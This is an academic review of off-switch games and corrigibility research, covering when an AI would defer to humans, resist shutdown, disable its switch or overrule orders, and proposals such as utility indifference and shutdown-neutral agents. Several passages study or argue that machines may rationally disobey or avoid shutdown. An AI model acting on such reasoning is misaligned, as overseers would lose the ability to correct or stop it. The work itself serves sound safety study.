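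*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an assistant agent should obey a human. In its model, a machine can take an action worth U to a human, while switching the machine off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first. It can act at once (disabling its off switch if necessary), switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.

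| Machine's move | Payoff if the human would switch it off | Payoff if the human would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players have the same payoffs, because the machine's only aim is to maximise the human's utility. A rational human lets the machine act whenever U is at least 0. Deferring to her then gives the machine U when the action is good for her and 0 when it is bad, which is never worse than either alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first theorem is that a machine can always do its best by deferring to a rational human. If the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than anything else, even if the machine is almost sure that the action is good.

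The theorem relies on the human's decision depending on U. If a lightning strike determined whether the machine stayed on, waiting would give the machine only a fraction of the action's expected utility, and it could do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off.

A machine that is certain of U is in a similar position. It can learn nothing about U from the human's decision, and she can change the outcome only by choosing wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a machine has no reason to avoid deferring to a perfectly rational human, but should not defer to one who might make a mistake. The argument from human irrationality is therefore correct about an assistant that is certain what people want. Even this assistant might need people, since it could know exactly what someone values and still lack some fact about the world that she knows.

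### Uncertainty against error

Most cases lie between these extremes. Suppose the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human's policy is the probability that she lets the machine act, which can vary with U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

incentive to defer = σ² · E[slope of the human's policy] − |μ| · Pr(correction).

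The incentive is the expected utility of waiting minus that of the machine's better alternative. When it is positive, the machine defers.

The second term is the machine's expected loss if the human's interventions were random. It is the product of |μ|, which measures how strongly the machine favours its best guess, and Pr(correction), the probability that the human overrules that guess.

The first term is the benefit of her knowledge. In it, σ² measures how much the machine has left to learn. The slope measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value to her rises, averaged over the values that the machine considers possible. The slope is zero if she decides at random, and close to zero if she almost always presses the switch whatever the machine proposes.

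Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible to give the child access to an off switch. Suppose the car's best estimate is that driving on is worth 10 units more than stopping. The passenger perceives the true difference plus a normally distributed error, and stops the car if the result is negative. The error has a standard deviation of 5 for an adult and 35 for a toddler.

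| Car's uncertainty (σ) | Passenger | Benefit of her knowledge | Cost of corrections | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Adult | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 12 | Toddler | 1.5 | 3.9 | −2.4 |
| 4 | Adult | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 4 | Toddler | 0.2 | 3.9 | −3.7 |

The uncertain car should defer to the adult but not to the toddler, who would stop it about 39 per cent of the time for reasons that have little to do with its driving. The more confident car should defer to neither, even though the adult is just as competent.

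Making a machine as uncertain as possible to encourage deference could make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it worse at picking actions to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. In their game, the human's decision is the machine's only source of further information. A machine with other sources could disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

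### How much error deference survives

Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, illustrates it with Alice and her AI assistant Rob, which is considering booking her an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the hotel's utility to Alice could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first and Alice answers correctly, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves. The hotel's average utility when she approves is 30, so deferring has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

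*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds a probability ε that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she prefers. She might be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. Deferring then gives her a hotel she likes with probability 0.6(1 − ε), and one she dislikes, worth −20 on average, with probability 0.4ε. The expected utility of deferring is 18(1 − ε) − 8ε = 18 − 26ε, which is higher than 10 if ε is below about 31 per cent.

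Neth's own calculation is for a more confident Rob, which thinks that the utility lies between −10 and 90:

| Rob's belief about the hotel | Book at once | Defer to Alice | Deferring is better if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26ε | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41ε | about 1.2% |

So the first Rob should defer to someone who gives the wrong answer three times in ten, while the second should overrule someone who is right 98 per cent of the time. If ε is 2 per cent, the second Rob's expected utility is 39.68 from deferring and 40 from booking at once. Hearing Alice's answer before deciding also gives 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. If she refuses, there is an 84 per cent chance that she dislikes the hotel. But she loses only 5 units on average by going to a hotel she dislikes, and she loses 45 by staying away if she refused by mistake. Booking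 despite her refusal therefore has an expected utility of about 2.8.

Rob's confidence therefore does more to end deference than Alice's errors alone. Neth points out that Rob could be confident enough to overrule Alice however rarely she errs. Rob could also be uncertain enough to defer to her, as long as she is right more than half the time. For example, if it thought that the utility of booking lay between −50 and 50, deferring would be worth 12.5(1 − 2ε), while booking and doing nothing would both be worth 0. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise lists human irrationality and agent overconfidence as weakening the case for deference. So even if a superintelligent system knows that people make mistakes, we can't tell from that alone whether it would defer to them.

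Confidence here depends on how good or bad an action might be, as well as on how likely it is to be good, so a small chance of disaster can be a strong reason to ask. Suppose Rob is 99 per cent sure that a plan is worth 10 to Alice, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is worth −500. Acting at once is worth 4.9. If Alice errs with probability ε, deferring is worth 9.9 − 14.9ε, so Rob should defer unless she errs more than about a third of the time.

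### A guarantee that depends on the prior

If Rob's confidence is justified, it may be right not to defer, just as the car is right to ignore the toddler. Neth worries that the confidence might not be justified. An uncertain assistant was attractive partly because its designers would not have to write down human preferences correctly. If people never made mistakes, a machine with almost any initial beliefs about their preferences would defer to them, and they could correct it. Once people can make mistakes, whether Rob defers depends on its prior, the probabilities it gives to different preferences before it hears from Alice. Neth thinks a correct prior is presumably as hard to specify as a correct reward function. If Rob starts out wrongly convinced that Alice loves expensive hotels, it will treat her refusals as slips of the tongue.

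Neth also considers a higher-stakes case, adapted from Russell, in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The machine is quite confident that people want this and thinks they might answer wrongly if asked, so it goes ahead without asking, and even one such mistake could be irreversible.

Designers could try to guarantee deference by making the machine assume that people never give misleading answers. Neth replies that the machine would then understand human psychology poorly. It would do badly at tasks such as playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players constantly mislead one another, so people would be unlikely to use it for important work. A wrong model of people can also cause a machine not to defer.

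He concludes that we can prove machines will defer only by making strong assumptions about the machine and its access to human preferences, and real machines may not satisfy those assumptions. Weaker assumptions fit more machines but don't guarantee that they will defer.

This is a good objection to the guarantee, but a weaker one to the idea of using uncertainty. In the orange-sky case, a machine with a sensible prior would give some probability to people hating the result for as long as there are people, and that alone could make asking worthwhile. This again relies on a sensible prior, as Neth could rightly reply, but a prior can include serious doubt about drastic and permanent changes without being correct in detail.

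### Agents that would rather not know

Neth also objects that some rational agents avoid free information, so Rob might not want to hear from Alice at all. Good's theorem assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, but Buchak's risk-averse agents do not, because they give extra weight to worse outcomes.

Suppose an agent with the weighting used earlier, r(p) = p², must decide whether to book a hotel that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. It can first read a review that is right 72 per cent of the time. After a favourable review, it would value booking at −10 + 0.72² × 20, or about 0.4, so it would book. After an unfavourable one, it would stay at home, which is worth 0. Before reading, it therefore faces a 14 per cent chance of −10, a 50 per cent chance of 0 and a 36 per cent chance of 10, which it values at −10 + 0.86² × 10 + 0.36² × 10, or about −1.3. It would rather stay at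 home without reading the review. An agent that maximised expected utility would expect to gain 2.2 by reading it.

Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can have the same problem. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not carry over to these agents under plausible existing theories of how they should choose. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers a cautious agent that judges each plan by the probabilities in its range that are worst for that plan. Free information can harm this agent if it has to act on what it learns, as an assistant must when it obeys a human. The information does no harm if the agent can still choose a plan that ignores it, as an assistant can when it only hears from the human again.

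Good's theorem also assumes that an agent is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. Neth argues in both papers that this is too much to expect. Exact revision is computationally intractable in general, and anything physical can malfunction, so a well-informed machine would assign some probability to misreading its evidence. Likewise, the gambler might refuse to listen to the stranger because she knows she is easily charmed. An agent with such doubts about itself can maximise expected utility and still have reason to refuse free information.

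These cases matter less if Alice never makes mistakes and Rob carries out her answer automatically. Deferring then turns out at least as well as booking or doing nothing, whatever she prefers, so Rob's attitude to risk makes no difference. Rob also does not have to revise any beliefs, so it cannot revise them badly. Aversion to information becomes a problem when Alice is fallible, or when Rob listens to her and then makes the decision itself.

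### Which mistakes matter

Neth's Alice is as likely to refuse a hotel she would love as one she would barely enjoy, whereas a noisily rational Alice makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If β = 0.5 in the standard formula, she wrongly refuses a hotel worth 2 units about 27 per cent of the time, but one worth 20 only about once in 22,000 times. For a hotel worth between −10 and 90, her overall error rate is about 2.8 per cent, more than twice Neth's threshold. Yet deferring to her is worth 40.44, still better than booking at once, because nearly all her mistakes are about hotels that matter little to her either way. Higher stakes do not always make people more consistent, however. Paying participants according to their decisions did not eliminate preference reversals.

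Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any pattern of mistakes and any belief about U. They model a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function. This is possible because the human has only two options, so choosing the worse one is the same as choosing the better one on a reversed scale. They show that the machine's best move depends on just five numbers:

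- the probability that the action is good for the human
- its average value if it is good
- its average value if it is bad
- the probability that she decides correctly if it is good
- the probability that she decides correctly if it is bad

The last two numbers separate two kinds of mistake that Neth's single error rate combines. Suppose Alice refuses a hotel she would like with probability r, and approves one she would dislike with probability w. For the confident Rob, deferring is worth 40.5(1 − r) − 0.5w. If she approves everything, this is 40, the same as booking at once, so Rob loses nothing by asking her. If she never approves a bad hotel but refuses 2 per cent of the good ones, it is 39.69, and Rob should overrule her. A machine that is confident in its plans therefore has more reason to avoid an overseer who refuses too often than one who approves too easily. This is a problem for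 safety, because people may want a cautious overseer for the plans that a machine is wrongly confident about.

### Machines that learn from imperfect choices

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that a human would not realistically try to minimise her own utility, and that Wängberg and colleagues' machine never learns what she wants. In their model, the human first sends the machine some of her choices, for example between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The machine estimates her utility function from these choices and finds a recipe that may be better than her usual one. It can then cook the new recipe, cook the usual one or let her decide. Both her earlier choices and her final decision contain random errors.

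In this setting, they again prove that the machine can always defer to a rational human, and that a machine with no uncertainty should never defer to one whose choices contain random errors. Uncertainty is necessary for deferring to this fallible human, but it is not always enough. They also show that if asking has any downside, a machine with no uncertainty should not defer even to a perfectly rational human, because it expects to learn nothing from the answer.

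They tested this with 1,000 simulated utility functions, giving the machine 30 error-prone choices for each. A machine that used a single best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three others that tracked their uncertainty in different ways sometimes did, and the differences between them were small. A rough measure of its own uncertainty may therefore be enough for a machine to keep a reason to defer. The result also shows how a machine could be overconfident without evidence for its confidence, since software that stores one estimate and cannot represent doubt will make it act as if it were certain.

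A machine can also overestimate how irrational people are. A follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), considers someone who has to choose between options she cannot rank. The job seeker with offers in Lisbon and Oslo might pick Lisbon on Monday and Oslo on Thursday because she was not allowed to say that she preferred neither. A machine that assumes she ranks every pair of options would interpret the change as an error and have less reason to defer to her. People who train chatbots by comparing pairs of answers often face the same forced choice. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they cannot choose, and representing their preferences with several utility functions instead of one.

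### When the human is rational but knows less

In all these games, the human knows how much the proposed action is worth to her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a machine may have reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational human.

In one of their examples, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant does not. The assistant writes code and knows whether it is legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, but she does not. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

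| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the assistant always waits for her, she should allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The assistant then bypasses her when a mistake would do little harm and consults her when it could crash the computer.

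If the assistant could tell her which code it had written, she could stop both bad combinations, and always deferring would give (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove in general that a machine can always defer to a rational human without loss if it can tell her everything it has observed, or if it knows nothing relevant that she doesn't. Smaller improvements in information or communication can reduce deference. In another version of the example, giving the woman more detail about her operating system makes it best for the assistant to defer less often, because the two can now divide the decisions between them more effectively. Letting the machine send her a limited message can have the same effect.

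A superintelligent system would probably know many things that it could not fully explain to people, which could give it a lasting reason not to defer. This reason does not depend on human irrationality, and acting on it serves people well if the payoffs include everything they care about. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs may be incomplete. For example, the woman may also want to approve every deletion herself. The table omits that preference, so the policy that scores 1.75 may be worse for her than the one that scores 1.

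People who lack the machine's information can also approve actions that they would otherwise reject. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that is about to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, but the human operator cannot see this. To her, the manoeuvre is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard, so she expects a value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve. Asking her carries a penalty of 100. The robot predicts that she would approve, so it goes ahead without asking and probably brings down the stack.

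The operator's estimate is reasonable given what she knows, but she doesn't consider what a question from the robot would mean. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it. Asking would then save 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average whenever the shelf was unsafe, even though the robot is only 50 per cent sure that she has these priorities. The example is somewhat artificial, since Tong's robot can only act or ask, not cancel the job itself. But Tong also shows how the problem can shrink over repeated rounds, as the operator sees the results of the robot's actions and learns to treat its questions as warnings.

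## What happens to deference as the machine learns

An uncertain assistant defers because people know something about their preferences that it doesn't. A superintelligent system would learn quickly, and the more it learned, the less reason it would have to defer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents this as an objection to relying on uncertainty for safety, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended it. If a machine obeys people only because of what they know, it does better to learn it from them and then stop obeying.

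### The option of learning first

In Arbital's example, a machine thinks that three utility functions are equally likely to be the right one. It starts to act on the first and sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It concludes that the first function was wrong, which leaves the second and third at 50 per cent each. It also believes that if it shuts down, people will pursue whichever function is right, though less skilfully than it could. With some illustrative payoffs, it has these options:

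| Option | If the second is right | If the third is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pursuing the first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pursue the second | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Pursue the third | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Compromise between them | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which is right, then pursue it | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Without the last option, the machine should shut down, because people would pursue the right goal, even though they would achieve only 7 where it could achieve 10. The case for shutting down usually gets stronger as the number of possible goals grows, because a compromise then serves each of them worse. The last option is better than shutting down because it combines the machine's skill with what people know.

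This can affect the machine's behaviour before it finishes learning. If it foresees that it will one day know enough to act alone, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Designers might try to remove the last option by making the machine believe that it can never discover which function is right. But then it would also have to believe that it could learn nothing about the right function from people's behaviour, so it would have no reason to expect them to pursue that function after the machine shut down. It would therefore have no reason to defer to them, and would maximise the average of the remaining functions as if that average were a fixed goal.

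*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a LessWrong post, gives a numerical example. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In each of 100 rounds, a machine can take action A, worth −1 to a human, or action B, worth 1. It doesn't know either value. In the first round it proposes A, and the human tells it to shut down. The machine correctly infers that A is bad for her, but shutting down would also end its chance to try B. So it ignores the instruction and proposes B in the second round, and she has gained 99 units by the end.

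Here the machine serves her better by disobeying, because her instructions are too limited to express what she wants. If she can also say "wait", she can reject A without ending the game, and the machine has no reason to resist when she does tell it to shut down. But if she wrongly says "shut down" 10 per cent of the time, the machine may again do better by ignoring her. Her mistakes would probably become more common as its plans became longer and harder to judge. It could ask about one small step at a time, but few people would want a household robot that asked permission to pick up each mug.

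### Why objections come to look like mistakes

A machine will keep deferring to people as it learns if they never object by mistake. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistant of this kind will shut down when it should, under conditions that include people never asking it to shut down when they would be better off if it continued. But real people sometimes object by mistake, so the machine has to judge whether each objection is a mistake, and its judgment depends on how confident it already was.

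In the discussion of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a contributor imagines a machine that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it may decide that she has a cognitive bias against admitting to plain tastes. Suppose the machine knows that she names the wrong flavour 10 per cent of the time. If it began by thinking the two flavours equally likely to be her favourite, her request would lower its probability for vanilla from 50 to 10 per cent. If it began at 99.9 per cent for vanilla, the same request would lower that probability only to 99.1 per cent, and the machine would conclude that she had almost certainly misspoken.

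That conclusion is correct if the machine had good evidence for the 99.9 per cent. If it didn't, she may be able to correct it by repeating her request. If her mistakes are independent, each request for chocolate divides the odds on vanilla by nine, so the fourth makes chocolate the likelier favourite. A machine that wrongly put her error rate at 40 per cent would need eighteen requests. If it assumed that a lasting bias would make her ask for chocolate every time, no number of requests would change its estimate, because it would have predicted all of them.

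### A robot that obeys less and less

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that learns from the orders it receives. In each round, a human orders one of ten actions. Each action has ten features with random values, and its reward to her is a weighted sum of those values. The robot sees the features but not her weights. She is noisily rational, with β = 0.5 in the formula given earlier. The robot finds the weights that make her orders so far most probable, then takes the action that has the highest reward under those weights, whether or not she ordered it.

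At first the robot obeys nearly every order the human gives. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. By then she is as well off as she would be if she never made a mistake and the robot always obeyed. Milli and colleagues prove that obeying every order is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational. The more irrational she is, the more she eventually gains from the robot's disobedience, but the gain arrives more slowly because the robot learns less from erratic orders.

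These results assume that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. Suppose a car can take three routes, which last 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and its model includes only their length. Its passenger orders the 30-minute route because it runs along the sea. The 20-minute route would be better if she liked short journeys, and the 40-minute route if she liked long ones. Unless she is completely indifferent to length, the car can only interpret her order as a mistake and will overrule her, even though choosing the route for its view is perfectly rational.

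The simulations show the same effect. When the robot's model left out some of the features, it obeyed less than it should have and sometimes earned less for the human than a robot that followed every order. When the model contained extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model and still ended up earning as much as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving machines models that are too complex rather than too simple.

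This robot chose the same action even when it misjudged how noisy the human was, because the mistake multiplied all its estimated weights by the same factor. The same mistake can change the choice of a robot that combines her orders with a prior, because its estimate of her noise determines how far her orders can move it from that prior. Such a robot would be the best possible one if its assumptions were correct, but they may be wrong, so Milli and colleagues suggest that a cruder method may be safer.

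They also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders whatever they are. For each, it checks whether any set of weights would make that order the best one. If too many orders fail this check, the robot's model is probably missing something, and it obeys from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

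Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, tried a related method on a robot arm. In one example, a person pushes the arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's model does not include distance from the table. The robot estimates β along with her goals. If her push doesn't fit any goal in its model well, its estimate of β falls, and it draws weaker conclusions about what she wants. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may still mistake a missing goal for slight noise, especially if its model is flexible enough to explain almost anything. A low β is also ambiguous, since a clumsy person with ordinary goals would produce it too.

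### When the machine starts out wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines machines that contain a programming mistake. In one case, a machine can launch a project or do something modest that is worth 1. People have one of two sets of values, and the machine thinks both are equally likely. The project is worth 2 under the first set and −50 under the second. One time in ten, a programmer has also made a sign error, which leads the machine to believe that the project is worth 54 under the second set. Things then go wrong as follows:

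1. The sign error and the second set of values occur together 5 per cent of the time.
2. People order the modest option. The machine thinks the project is worth either 2 or 54, and both are better than 1, so no order can change its mind. It launches the project.
3. People order it to shut down. It values shutdown at 0, so it carries on.
4. People lose 50. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5, which is more than they can gain in the other 95 per cent, where the most they can get is 2.

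The machine remains uncertain about human values, and it believes that people almost always give the right order. Neither helps, because the machine is not uncertain about the thing it has wrong.

Carey then supposes that designers force the machine to obey shutdown orders. People can order the modest option, then order a shutdown if the machine launches the project anyway. That gives them 1 when the machine works properly and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty machine will take any route it can find to its project that avoids the switch, because people occasionally give wrong orders and going near the switch risks a mistaken shutdown. Human error gives the machine a reason to avoid the switch, although the error that causes the harm is in the machine.

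The test that Milli and colleagues propose would not catch every such fault. Carey describes a machine that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. People always order the good one, so the machine predicts their orders perfectly and passes the test, but when it starts to act for itself, it performs the bad one.

Carey's worked cases all involve errors in the reward function, but he notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problems with "trivial modification". *The Veto Variable* extends the warning to a wrong prior about how rational people are, as with the machine that needed eighteen requests for chocolate.

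### Whether a well-informed machine needs to defer

Defenders of uncertainty reply that a machine which has learned what people want has no need to defer. In Arbital's example, the machine refuses to shut down because it expects to serve people better than they would serve themselves. If it is right, they benefit from the refusal, just as a toddler who wishes his parents dead during a tantrum benefits when they ignore the wish. Such a machine would also have reason to learn a great deal before doing anything drastic. If it expected to act for a billion years, spending a thousand of them on one question would take a millionth of its time. That would be worthwhile if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that the answer would double the value of everything it did afterwards.

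Arbital accepts that deference would be unnecessary if designers could write a prior that reliably led the machine to what people value, but objects that a machine with a flawed prior would resist shutdown just as firmly. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Once the machine has asked people and learned that the colour is red, it needs nothing more from them.

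Astral Codex Ten also published replies from Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell objected that the paperclip machine could be certain of something terrible only if its designers had given zero probability to everything people actually want. With a reasonable prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He argued that even if the prior excluded people's true utility function but allowed one that was 0.1 per cent different, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve by themselves.

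Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks that under any rule anyone now knows how to write, the machine's average estimate of human values at that point would be so wrong that acting on it would destroy everything people care about.

Russell's 0.1 per cent measures how far the learned goal is from the right one. Designers make their mistakes in the rule for learning the goal, and a small mistake there can have a large effect, as when Carey's programmer got one sign wrong. But people give overwhelming evidence that they do not want to be killed, and a learning rule would have to be badly wrong to miss it. Yudkowsky's prediction therefore seems too confident as a claim about every learning rule, though it could be a serious worry even if it were true of only some.

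Another response is to accept Arbital's argument but conclude only that uncertainty postpones the hard part of the problem. Once a machine has gathered all the evidence it can, its behaviour depends on whether its learning procedure converges on the right answer. More observation cannot guarantee that, because human behaviour alone does not show which actions reflect people's goals and which are errors.

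More optimistic researchers hope that cognitive science can keep pace with AI, so that each generation of machines has a good enough model of human error. Designers could also have a weaker system learn people's preferences, then inspect what it had learned before passing it to a stronger one. Both plans would be carried out while people can still correct the machine. It is unclear how much they could achieve in practice. Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021) that assistance games, the wider family of models that includes the off-switch game, are mainly a tool for analysis, and that current methods could not track the kinds of uncertainty an advanced system would need. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, in *AssistanceZero*, likewise say that applying assistance games to complex environments requires an accurate model of how users behave.

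Astral Codex Ten suggests that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. People correct a machine by objecting, so its model of human error matters most here, because it determines how the machine interprets their objections. Some defenders of uncertainty think a competent reasoner would notice if the model failed. If people were visibly terrified of its plan, and talking to them showed that they were not confused, it should suspect that it had never considered what they really wanted. But it would suspect this only if their terror surprised it, and a machine that expected people to panic at any great change, even a good one, would not be surprised.

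## Deference that does not depend on trust in human judgement

A machine that dismisses people's terror as panic might still stop when they ask, if its reasons for stopping do not depend on what it thinks of their judgement. AI researchers have looked for ways to build machines that defer in this way. Moral and political philosophers have asked the related question of why anyone should respect a decision they think is mistaken.

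### Corrigibility and indifference

Corrigibility is a disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, define it by four requirements. A corrigible machine:

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not manipulate or deceive them
- repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the damage
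- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other machines

They doubt that uncertainty or penalties would be enough. A machine that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but is unsure what produces it, would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. A machine penalised for deception would have a reason to search for ways of misleading people that its definition of deception doesn't cover.

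They then consider a simpler problem, in which a machine has one utility function for normal work and switches to another, which rewards shutting down, when someone presses its shutdown button. The machine's behaviour depends on which function offers it more utility. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to it. If shutting down is worth 2, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 50, it gains by getting them to press the button, and might do something alarming to make them press it.

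An obvious remedy is to make the AI expect the same utility whether or not someone presses its shutdown button. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people. The AI would normally have a reason to seize the detonator or control the guard, and indifference would remove that reason. Soares and colleagues achieve this with a form of compensation. If someone presses the button, the AI gets the utility of shutting down, minus the utility it expected from shutting down, plus the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed. They prove that this AI shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it would not give up any utility to make a press more or less likely. Both results hold whatever the AI thinks of the person pressing.

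The compensation creates two new problems. Suppose the machine is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and could make that machinery stop too when someone presses the shutdown button. If this takes any extra effort, the machine won't do it, because the compensation makes up for whatever it loses by failing to stop properly. *Human Control* therefore treats obeying and shutting down as separate events, and counts a system as shut down only if its subagents have also stopped.

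The machine also acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if the coin lands tails, so it expects 5 from watching the toss. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button will stay unpressed only on heads. The machine would then expect 10 if the button is not pressed, and the compensation would give it 10 on tails too, so it builds the arm. A machine that could not reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

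Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all their requirements. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that it would turn itself off if it escaped human control. Such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that this is not a very serious problem.

### Why ordinary preferences lead to interference

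In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that the difficulty extends well beyond machines that maximise expected utility. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it or try to get it pressed. His first theorem shows that if the agent prefers the button to stay unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions, including that the agent has transitive preferences, thinks at least one step ahead and does not care about interfering with the button for its own sake.

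This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem implies that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference if its preferences are complete and transitive. He imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in each. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts in a short life and two in a long one. It prefers three facts in a long life to two, so it must also prefer three in a long life to three in a short one. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short-life outcome and a long-life outcome, the agent can be indifferent in at most six, so it has a motive to influence the button in at least 30.

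Interfering usually takes time or energy, but Thornley's third theorem shows that this protects people only weakly. Any agent that will sometimes give up something now for a larger gain later will also, in some cases, give up something now to influence whether the button is pressed later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

Thornley's theorems don't assume that the agent thinks people are irrational. The agent would interfere just as readily with a shutdown button held by a perfect reasoner who had different goals.

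### No preference about when to stop

Thornley's remedy is to give up completeness. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, where length is the time until shutdown. The fact-finder would still prefer five facts to four when comparing two short lives or two long ones of equal length. But it would have no preference between any short life and any long one, however many facts either contained. This is a preferential gap like the job seeker's between Lisbon and Oslo, except that no number of extra facts would close it. The job seeker's rule about options already turned down would also protect the agent from money pumps.

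Thornley and colleagues define preferences by behaviour, so an agent has no preference between two options if it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. One objection is that an agent with no preference between a short life and a long one might accept shutdown on Monday and resist it on Tuesday. They reply that in the real world the agent never chooses between a certain short life and a certain long one, because either could happen whatever it does. It can only shift the odds, and they expect a competent agent not to give anything up to do that when it has no preference between the outcomes.

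Suppose that a machine is cataloguing a library's books, and the librarian plans to shut it down tonight because she has misread the budget. The machine can leave its switch alone, or spend an hour disabling it:

| | Books if shut down tonight | Books if shut down in a week | Chance of lasting the week | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 40 | 20% | 16 |
| Disable the switch | 8 | 38 | 80% | 32 |

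A machine that maximises the average number of books disables the switch. A neutral machine compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Because 10 is more than 8 and 40 is more than 38, it leaves the switch alone. It may be certain that the librarian is wrong and that another week's work would be far more valuable than stopping tonight. But it never weighs one shutdown time against another when choosing, so it would leave the switch alone even if the extra week were worth 4,000 books.

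This works only if resisting shutdown would take time or resources away from sorting books. If the quickest way to sort the books is to stack them in front of the switch, a neutral machine has no reason to stack them elsewhere. Neutrality also doesn't determine what the machine will do if disabling the switch would let it sort more books before one possible shutdown time but fewer before the other. Thornley and colleagues call their argument that training for random choice will produce neutral behaviour in the real world "somewhat speculative".

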